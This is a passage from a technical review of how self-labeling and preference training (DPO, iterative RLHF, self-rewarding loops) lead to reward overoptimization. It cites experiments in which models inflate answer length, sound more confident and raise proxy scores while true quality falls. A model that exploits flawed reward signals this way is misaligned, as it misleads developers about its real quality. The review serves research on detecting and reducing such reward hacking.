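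The remedy is a soft label based on consistency. The current model and the one from the previous round each rank the five answers. If C is the share of pairs that both rank in the same order, averaged over all prompts, the loss becomes

C · (loss if the top answer wins) + (1 − C) · (loss if the bottom answer wins)

C replaces the label's probability p in the gradient formula, so training pushes the margin toward log(C/(1 − C)) instead of widening it forever. The target margin is 1.0 at C = 0.73 and 2.4 at C = 0.92. Unlike a soft label taken from the model's own belief, C comes from comparing two models, so it can change the policy.

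The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, all of which have known correct answers.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard self-labels | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| Consistency-based soft labels | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

With hard labels, the losses grew from 0.3 points in the second round to 7 points in the fifth. A steady rate of random mistakes would more likely slow learning than cause an accelerating decline. Prompt reuse alone doesn't explain the decline either. The later rounds must have reused prompts, since there were only about 21,000 and each round used almost 10,000, but the soft-label run used just as many per round and lost only 1 point from its peak. This is some of the strongest evidence that errors in the implicit reward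 can build up through self-labels, although it comes from one model and isn't a direct measure of how many labels were wrong.

Soft labels also make each update smaller, which alone could protect a model. Wang and colleagues tested this by reducing the weight of the hard-label loss to a quarter. Accuracy after two rounds was 81.3%, better than with the full weight but below the 83.4% for soft labels. They didn't extend this test to the later rounds, when most of the damage occurred.

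Llama 2 deteriorated much sooner. Hard self-labels lowered its accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while the same procedure with outside labels raised it to 59.4%. The outside labels had an advantage because they used the benchmarks' correct answers as well as a separate reward model. Even so, the comparison shows that the self-labels caused the decline, not the sampling or the repeated use of DPO. It doesn't show a feedback loop, because Llama 2's labels may have been poor from the first round.

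C measures consistency, not accuracy, so it stays high if successive versions of a model both overrate long answers. After the second round of soft labels, the model ordered 92% of pairs the same way as its predecessor, but the rankings were at most about 70% accurate, and the soft labels were still overconfident.

In the first round, no earlier model in the loop has an implicit reward, so Wang and colleagues compare a ranking by log(π/π₀) with one by log π₀. The two rankings tend to disagree because log(π/π₀) subtracts log π₀. Wang and colleagues report an initial average C of 0.39. If they used that value in the first round, the soft labels leaned toward the answers with the lower implicit reward, and the 1.5-point gain can't have come from trusting the model's own ranking.

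### Two scores in one model

Prompting a language model to judge answers provides a second score from the same weights. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that Mistral-7B's prompted judgments and its implicit reward disagreed on about half of all pairs in each of three rounds.

If even one of the two scores is random, they will disagree about half the time, however accurate the other is, so this rate doesn't mean that both were useless. The prompted judge was probably the weaker one. On RewardBench, a collection of labeled pairs, it was right only about 50% of the time, and the implicit reward did better.

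Zhou and colleagues propose training on a pair only when both scores are higher for the same response, and adding a loss that pushes the two scores toward agreement. They also recompute the labels at every training step instead of once per round. They compared this method with three other sources of labels, using 4,000 randomly chosen prompts in each round. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

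| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 24% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% | 46% |
| Separate reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 37% |
| Both internal scores, trained to agree | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% | 104% |

With the implicit reward alone, the model improved in the second and third rounds, and its total gain was about 60% of the gain with the separate reward model. The self-labels were less useful than outside labels but didn't become harmful, which looks more like ordinary label noise than a feedback loop. Drawing new prompts each round may have helped, which would support the suggestion that DICE declined partly because it reused prompts. Three rounds may also be too few to reveal a feedback loop, since Llama 3 lost most of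 its accuracy in the fourth and fifth rounds of hard self-labels.

Answers became longer even when an outside reward model supplied the labels, so growing length alone doesn't prove that a model is reinforcing its own bias. A stronger sign is a raw win rate that rises without any improvement after adjusting for length. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on its own prompted judgments. Its raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% and its answers nearly doubled in length, but its length-adjusted win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

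Agreement between scores is useful when their mistakes are independent. If each score is right on 65% of pairs, they agree on about 55% of pairs, and the shared label is right 78% of the time. Training them to agree could weaken this benefit, because they might come to share the same mistakes. On RewardBench, however, labels were more accurate on pairs where both scores agreed than labels from either score alone, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct this accuracy rose with further rounds. Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round without the agreement loss and again without the filter, and the win rate was about 2 points lower each time. The large overall gain is somewhat uncertain because responses doubled in length and the adjustment for length may not be perfect.

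### Self-labels alongside outside labels

Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, use the implicit reward both to filter labeled pairs and to label new ones. After a first pass of ordinary DPO, they keep the 70% of labeled pairs in which the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by the most. They replace the rest with new self-labeled pairs, made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. To limit bias from any one round, the score is a weighted average of the implicit rewards from the last two rounds, with 70% of the weight on the newer one.

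The filter tends to remove pairs whose label contradicts the score, the opposite of the filter that Qi and colleagues propose. This works well against random mistakes, for example when the score is right 70% of the time, its mistakes are independent of the labels', and a developer keeps only the pairs on which score and label agree.

| Correct labels before filtering | Pairs kept | Correct labels among kept pairs | Correct labels among discarded pairs |
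|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 90% | 63% |
| 60% | 54% | 78% | 39% |

In both cases, the remaining labels are more accurate, but every remaining pair agrees with the score. The filter discards the outside judge's labels that could have corrected the score's errors, including any consistent bias. If the original labels are fairly accurate, most of the discarded ones are correct.

Ko and colleagues tested the method on random noise by swapping the winner and loser in 20% or 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs. The method's lead over ordinary and iterative DPO was much larger than on the unaltered data. Such a filter can detect random swaps because they have no pattern for the model to learn. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that the labels and the score share.

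In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, training on the pairs the filter selected produced an implicit reward that depended less on length than the one produced by training on all pairs, and it matched GPT-4's ratings just as well. Selection by implicit reward therefore doesn't always strengthen length bias. But an outside judge had labeled these pairs, while DICE's first-round labels came from the model itself.

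On two other datasets, Ko and colleagues measured the effects of the filter and the self-labels separately. The figures are win rates for the same small model.

| Training method | HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless chat) | TL;DR (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO on the original pairs | 63.0% | 59.6% |
| New answers labeled by a separate reward model | 64.6% | 59.5% |
| Filter only | 65.4% | 61.0% |
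| Filter and self-labels | 66.1% | 62.7% |

Self-labels added 0.7 and 1.7 points beyond the filter, so they seem useful but aren't the main source of the gain on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, with the amount of data fixed, mixtures with 30% to 70% self-labeled pairs worked better than either kind alone. When Ko and colleagues kept the filtered pairs and added more self-labeled ones, performance rose until there were twice as many as in the original dataset, then dropped slightly at three times. They suggest that either bias in the model or repetitive answers caused the drop. The drop is too small to count as evidence of a feedback loop.

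Averaging the rewards over rounds also made little difference. At the chosen setting, the selected pairs overlapped 94% with those selected using the latest reward alone. The win rate varied by only a few points across settings and was lowest when the older reward had most of the weight.

### Measuring the loop directly

The clearest test of feedback comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where researchers can check every reward against the correct answer. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* studies models that reward their own solutions by majority vote, by how common an answer is, or by a prompted judgment. These are not implicit rewards, but they similarly depend on the model being trained.

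The study defines three measures. The first is the average difference between the reward a solution gets and the reward it deserves. The second, coupling, is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward based only on the policy's own solutions. The third, skew, compares the ratio of missed to undeserved rewards with the ratio that unbiased mistakes would produce.

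Suppose a model gives ten solutions to each of two problems. All ten solutions to the first problem are correct. On the second, two are correct and the other eight share the same wrong answer, so a majority vote rewards those eight and gives the two correct solutions nothing.

| Measure | Calculation over both problems | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10 wrong rewards out of 20 | 0.5 |
| Coupling | The policy's own vote sets every reward | 1 |
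| Skew | 2/8 missed to undeserved rewards, minus 12/8 correct to wrong solutions | −1.25 |

The negative skew means undeserved rewards are more common than they would be if mistakes affected correct and wrong solutions equally often. Ordinary label noise would have a skew near zero and no special connection to the policy's own votes.

To separate the effects, the study started with correct rewards for arithmetic problems and added different kinds of error. More random noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse, so enough errors can ruin training even without feedback. With the amount of noise held constant, undeserved rewards did more harm than missed ones, because they train the model to repeat mistakes, whereas missed rewards weaken useful updates. Stronger coupling amplified the model's existing tendencies, so it helped when the majority answer was correct and hurt when it was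 wrong.

In the real self-rewarding runs, the rewards got worse as the model trained on them, and the model's accuracy stopped improving. This is direct evidence that training on errors in the rewards leads to more errors.

The proposed remedy trains two models on different problems and bases the rewards on both models' solutions, giving less weight to the majority answer when the models' confidence is low. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

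| Source of rewards | Average accuracy | Problems with at least one correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| How common the answer is | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted judgment | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Two models together | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Training on majority-vote labels achieved more than half the improvement of training on correct answers, so here too self-supplied rewards were useful on average. But the model found a correct solution to fewer problems than before training, which did not happen when it trained on correct answers. The theory of sharpening predicts both effects. Using two models avoided most of the loss. Removing the second model hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method, even though both models started from the same weights.

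## Experiments that compare the training score with a held-out standard

Unlike mathematics problems, most chatbot questions have no answer key, and having people judge every checkpoint of every training run would cost too much. Many experiments on overoptimization therefore use a large reward model as a "gold" stand-in for true quality. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller proxy model is trained on those labels, and the language model is trained against the proxy. The researchers track both scores as the language model moves away from its starting point. Other experiments use GPT-4's judgments or a large set of test questions kept out of training as the standard.

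### The gold-model design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimized the proxy score with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was approximately

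best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise and then fall. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. At a divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers, the gold score is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

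Larger proxies and more labels both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

The simplest form of the winner's curse can't explain why the gold score falls. When errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier 16-answer example, the proxy overstates the gain, but the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have a different distribution or another problem is involved, such as a proxy that fails on unfamiliar answers.

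### How much optimization the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of labels. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Choosing the best of 16 answers has a KL divergence of 1.84, so with plenty of labels the gain is at most 1.92 standard deviations. In the earlier 16-answer example, choosing by a perfect score would gain 1.77, and choosing by the noisy score gained 1.25.

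Increasing the number of comparisons M from 1,000 to 1 million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41% when labels are the bottleneck. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference policy can't raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold scores. But the proof assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on their rewards. Iterative DPO breaks this assumption because earlier labels influence which answers the policy generates next.

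### Ensembles of reward models

One early remedy was to train several proxy reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. They also ran tests in which 25% of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between people.

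With best-of-n sampling, both cautious scores kept the gold score from falling, even at 12,500 answers per prompt. The plain average did not when labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

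The five models shared a base model and training data, so this method mainly catches errors that vary with the random seed, not biases that all five share.

### The same curve in DPO

DPO models overoptimize too, even though they have no separate proxy reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, a method that stops widening a pair's margin at a set value. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

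For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak KL penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after seeing only about 25% of the data and got worse with further training in the same pass. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to overoptimization and showed little or no decline at the largest size.

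The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted the DPO results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well, so the formula's good fit doesn't establish that the reinforcement learning and DPO results share a cause.

The implicit reward was a poor predictor of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the share of labeled pairs it ordered correctly had almost no relation to the win rate, and for IPO the relation disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more useful, so a developer who chooses a checkpoint by either measure could keep one from well after the win rate peaked.

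These models trained on a fixed set of pairs, so their decline didn't involve a feedback loop. The same is true of Zephyr's decline on the original pairs in the DICE experiments. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports another case on fixed data, in which DPO models scored worse with a gold judge after training on a full dataset than after 100,000 examples.

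### Why no separate reward model is needed

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the DPO loss restricts the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference policy gives equally often. The data contain two labels: A is preferred to B in one, and B to A in the other. The loss depends only on the margin between A and B, so it is lowest when that margin is zero.

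| Policy | A | B | C | Margin between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the unlabeled answer | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 |
| Almost always gives the unlabeled answer | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0 |

Both policies fit the labels equally well, and nobody has judged C. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model can also be wrong about C, but the policy has to find and exploit that error during reinforcement learning. In DPO, a high implicit reward for C already means that the policy gives C more often.

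To test this, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. The problem can therefore occur without a complex language model, but the test doesn't show how much of the decline in the Reddit experiment came from this problem.

### Giving less weight to old answers

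Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, argue that the KL penalty built into DPO stops working as the policy moves away from its data. Let ρ be the reward margin divided by β. Near the start of training, when ρ is close to zero, the loss for a pair is about

log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The second term widens the margin, and the third limits how far it widens. If the current policy wrote both answers, the third term pulls it toward the reference policy in the same direction as a KL penalty would. If the reference policy wrote them, the two directions stop matching as the current policy diverges from the reference policy. The third term then tends to lower the probability of both answers, which moves probability to answers outside the data.

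Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] · [π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)]

so that old pairs count roughly as often as the current policy would produce them. In the first worked example, the two log-ratios were 8 and −3, which gives a weight of e⁵, or about 148. To stop a few pairs from dominating, Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight. After the further training in that example, the log-ratios were −2 and −17. The weight is then e^(−19), so the pair has almost no effect.

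On Reddit summaries judged by a gold model, most methods other than IS-DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weak (β = 0.01). IS-DPO stayed closer to that policy and didn't decline over two passes through the data. The table shows results on other tasks, where χPO is an alternative with a stronger penalty.

| | DPO | χPO | IS-DPO |
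|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless chat, win rate judged by GPT-4 | 71.1% | 67.2% | 74.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.39 | 5.09 | 5.44 |

The gains over DPO are modest. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the average ratio between the policies fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs affected the model, which they compare to early stopping. IS-DPO may thus prevent damage mainly by ending training at a good point. It can't be used to determine whether the answers that the policy now prefers are any better, because that requires new labels.

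### Repeated rounds with new labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether new labels solve the problem. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model on the labels and used reinforcement learning to train the policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most proxies had 70 million. Nearly all the results are averages over eight seeds.

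The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive, at least when every round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every training setup the researchers tried.

The two choices that mattered most were which labels to train each new proxy on and where to start each round's policy. Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. This agrees with the simulation of alignment collapse, where keeping all past data also largely fixed the problem. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once they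 had overoptimized, even though the newer proxies were more accurate. Starting partway between the old and new policies helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

The failure to recover matters for iterative DPO, which commonly continues training from the latest policy and also makes it the new reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that this passes one round's errors to the next and may amplify them. Wolf and colleagues' results are consistent with that argument, but they come from reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, where a developer can discard the policy and keep the reward model. In DPO the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so restarting the policy also erases the implicit reward. The closest equivalent in DPO is to reset the weights and retrain on every label collected so far, as Muldrew and colleagues did.

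### The winner's curse measured directly

In these experiments, several kinds of error affect the proxy at once. Hu and Tang isolate the effect of selection by studying models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, a Qwen model writes four new versions of its current instruction and tests them on the same small set of questions with known answers. The "greedy" rule keeps the best version if it beats the current one. Hu and Tang measure true accuracy on another 600 questions.

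Hu and Tang fixed their main hypotheses before starting the confirmatory runs, which covered two models and three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), classifying messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The final score was higher than accuracy on the held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256.

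The next table shows how the error changed, in percentage points. The prediction comes from the selection formula, adjusted because the loop keeps only changes that seem to help. The last column is relative to the starting instruction's error.

| Selection questions | Overstatement of changes kept in the first generation | Predicted overstatement | Inflation after 11 to 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
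| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The formula works well on average, although it misses by several points for some tasks. Inflation grows over the generations, but far more slowly than if every generation added 9 points. Part of the reason may be an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 selection questions right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% will get about 11 right, so the loop will usually reject it. The lucky score makes the loop less likely to accept real gains as well as further false ones.

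A loop's selection score can therefore rise steadily without any real improvement. On Banking77, the smaller model's selection score rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions, while its held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The problem persisted when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an already good instruction. It also affected GEPA, a widely known instruction optimizer that chooses among versions by their scores on a validation set.

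| System and task | Selection questions | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |

### Stricter rules and untouched questions

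Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules for accepting a rewrite. One shrinks the measured gains using results from a pilot run, another selects a rewrite on half the questions and confirms it on the other half, and the third requires a statistically significant improvement. None did better than the greedy rule over whole runs. With 16 questions, the first two ended 2.1 and 1.6 points below it on average, though chance could explain either difference. The significance test lost 7 to 12 points on TREC because it rejected too many useful changes.

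Measuring progress separately worked much better than changing the rule. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The scoring took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, so detecting smaller improvements would take a few hundred questions.

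### From instructions to weights

The result applies most directly to the choices developers make around weight training. A developer who picks the best of several checkpoints, rounds or values of β on a small validation set faces the same selection problem. The same remedy applies, as long as the untouched prompts have correct answers or a reliable outside judge.

It is less clear how well the numbers apply to pairs selected by implicit reward. Testing an instruction on 256 questions instead of 16 reduces the random error in its score. The implicit reward has no such measurement noise, and its bias toward longer answers doesn't average out over more prompts. An instruction loop also keeps the same scoring questions, whereas self-labeled DPO changes the score whenever it changes the policy. Lock-in might then disappear, because training can raise both the error and the scores of later answers.

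DPO also averages over thousands of pairs, so an answer that scored well by chance has much less effect than an instruction that did. Hu and Tang's findings show that the winner's curse can account for large false gains in a self-improvement loop, but they don't predict the size of the effect in DPO.

### Removing one bias may strengthen another

A held-out test can still miss a problem if it uses the wrong answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong reward model, subtracting a per-token penalty meant to remove a preference for long answers. They ran four seeds at each setting.

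| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose slightly and its accuracy fell by 15 points. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias redirects training toward another. Reward models often favor confident answers, and cutting expressions of doubt is an easy way to shorten an answer. Because confidence rose so little, shorter answers may have hurt accuracy in other ways too. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

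Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from substitution, even if the evaluator knows every answer's true reward. The same corrected reward model can improve one policy and harm another because they start from different answers. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to examine answers from the policies trained before and after the correction, and measure other biases as well as quality. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough evidence to do this.

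The length penalty in DICE is a correction of this kind. DICE's higher length-adjusted win rate suggests that the penalty helped overall, but doesn't rule out a new bias in some other feature of the answers.

### Evidence from released models

Most of these experiments use small research models. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They then used a separate reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of other leading models.

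A larger gap in log-probability between the better and worse answers didn't reliably improve the results. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps came with worse performance after about 1,000 training steps. Making the better answers more likely didn't always help either. Shi and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron added a term to the loss to keep those answers likely.

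Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that don't require a judge. Both concern the ten most probable tokens at each step. One is that the probabilities of these tokens become more even and then less even, and the other is that their combined probability falls. Either can indicate that the model is shifting from good answers to unfamiliar ones.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) suggests a different check for agents that use software tools. Across 16 DPO configurations, the most useful sign was whether the implicit reward of correct responses stayed above zero, meaning the model hadn't become less likely to give them. This sign was more informative than the margin or the share of pairs ordered correctly. In one configuration that overfitted, the score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues, by contrast,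 found that summaries improved at first while the preferred answers became less likely. The results may differ because a correct tool call has few possible wordings, unlike a good summary.

The Command R experiments used a single pass over fixed data, so they provide little evidence about repeated rounds. Mistral AI's finding that online DPO worked better than fixed data for Ministral 3 is more relevant, but comparing finished models doesn't show whether the training score became less accurate during training.

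### What a gap between the scores can't reveal

Suppose a policy's average training score rises by 2 points over several rounds, but its gold score rises by only 1. The missing point could come from selection, if training favored answers whose scores were too high by chance. It could also come from distribution shift, if the score was accurate for the original answers but too high for a new style the policy adopted. Comparing the training score with the gold score would show the same gap in both cases. More labels on the original kinds of answer would reduce chance errors in the score but might not reduce its errors on the new style.

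Selection with independent normal errors can't lower the gold score, so a fall rules it out as the only cause. The fall doesn't show whether heavy-tailed errors or distribution shift is responsible. In iterative DPO, the two are also hard to separate by experiment, because the policy moves toward the answers it overrates and the shifted policy then generates the next round's data.

The design is least informative about errors in the judge. In the experiments of Gao, Wolf and their colleagues, the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so any flaw in it counted as true quality. Using a different judge for the final test makes a decline harder to interpret. Rafailov and colleagues trained on existing preference data but evaluated with GPT-4, so part of the decline might reflect differences between GPT-4's judgments and those of the original labelers. If the gold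 model and the proxy both overrate the same new style, both scores rise and the gap between them disappears, even as the answers get worse.
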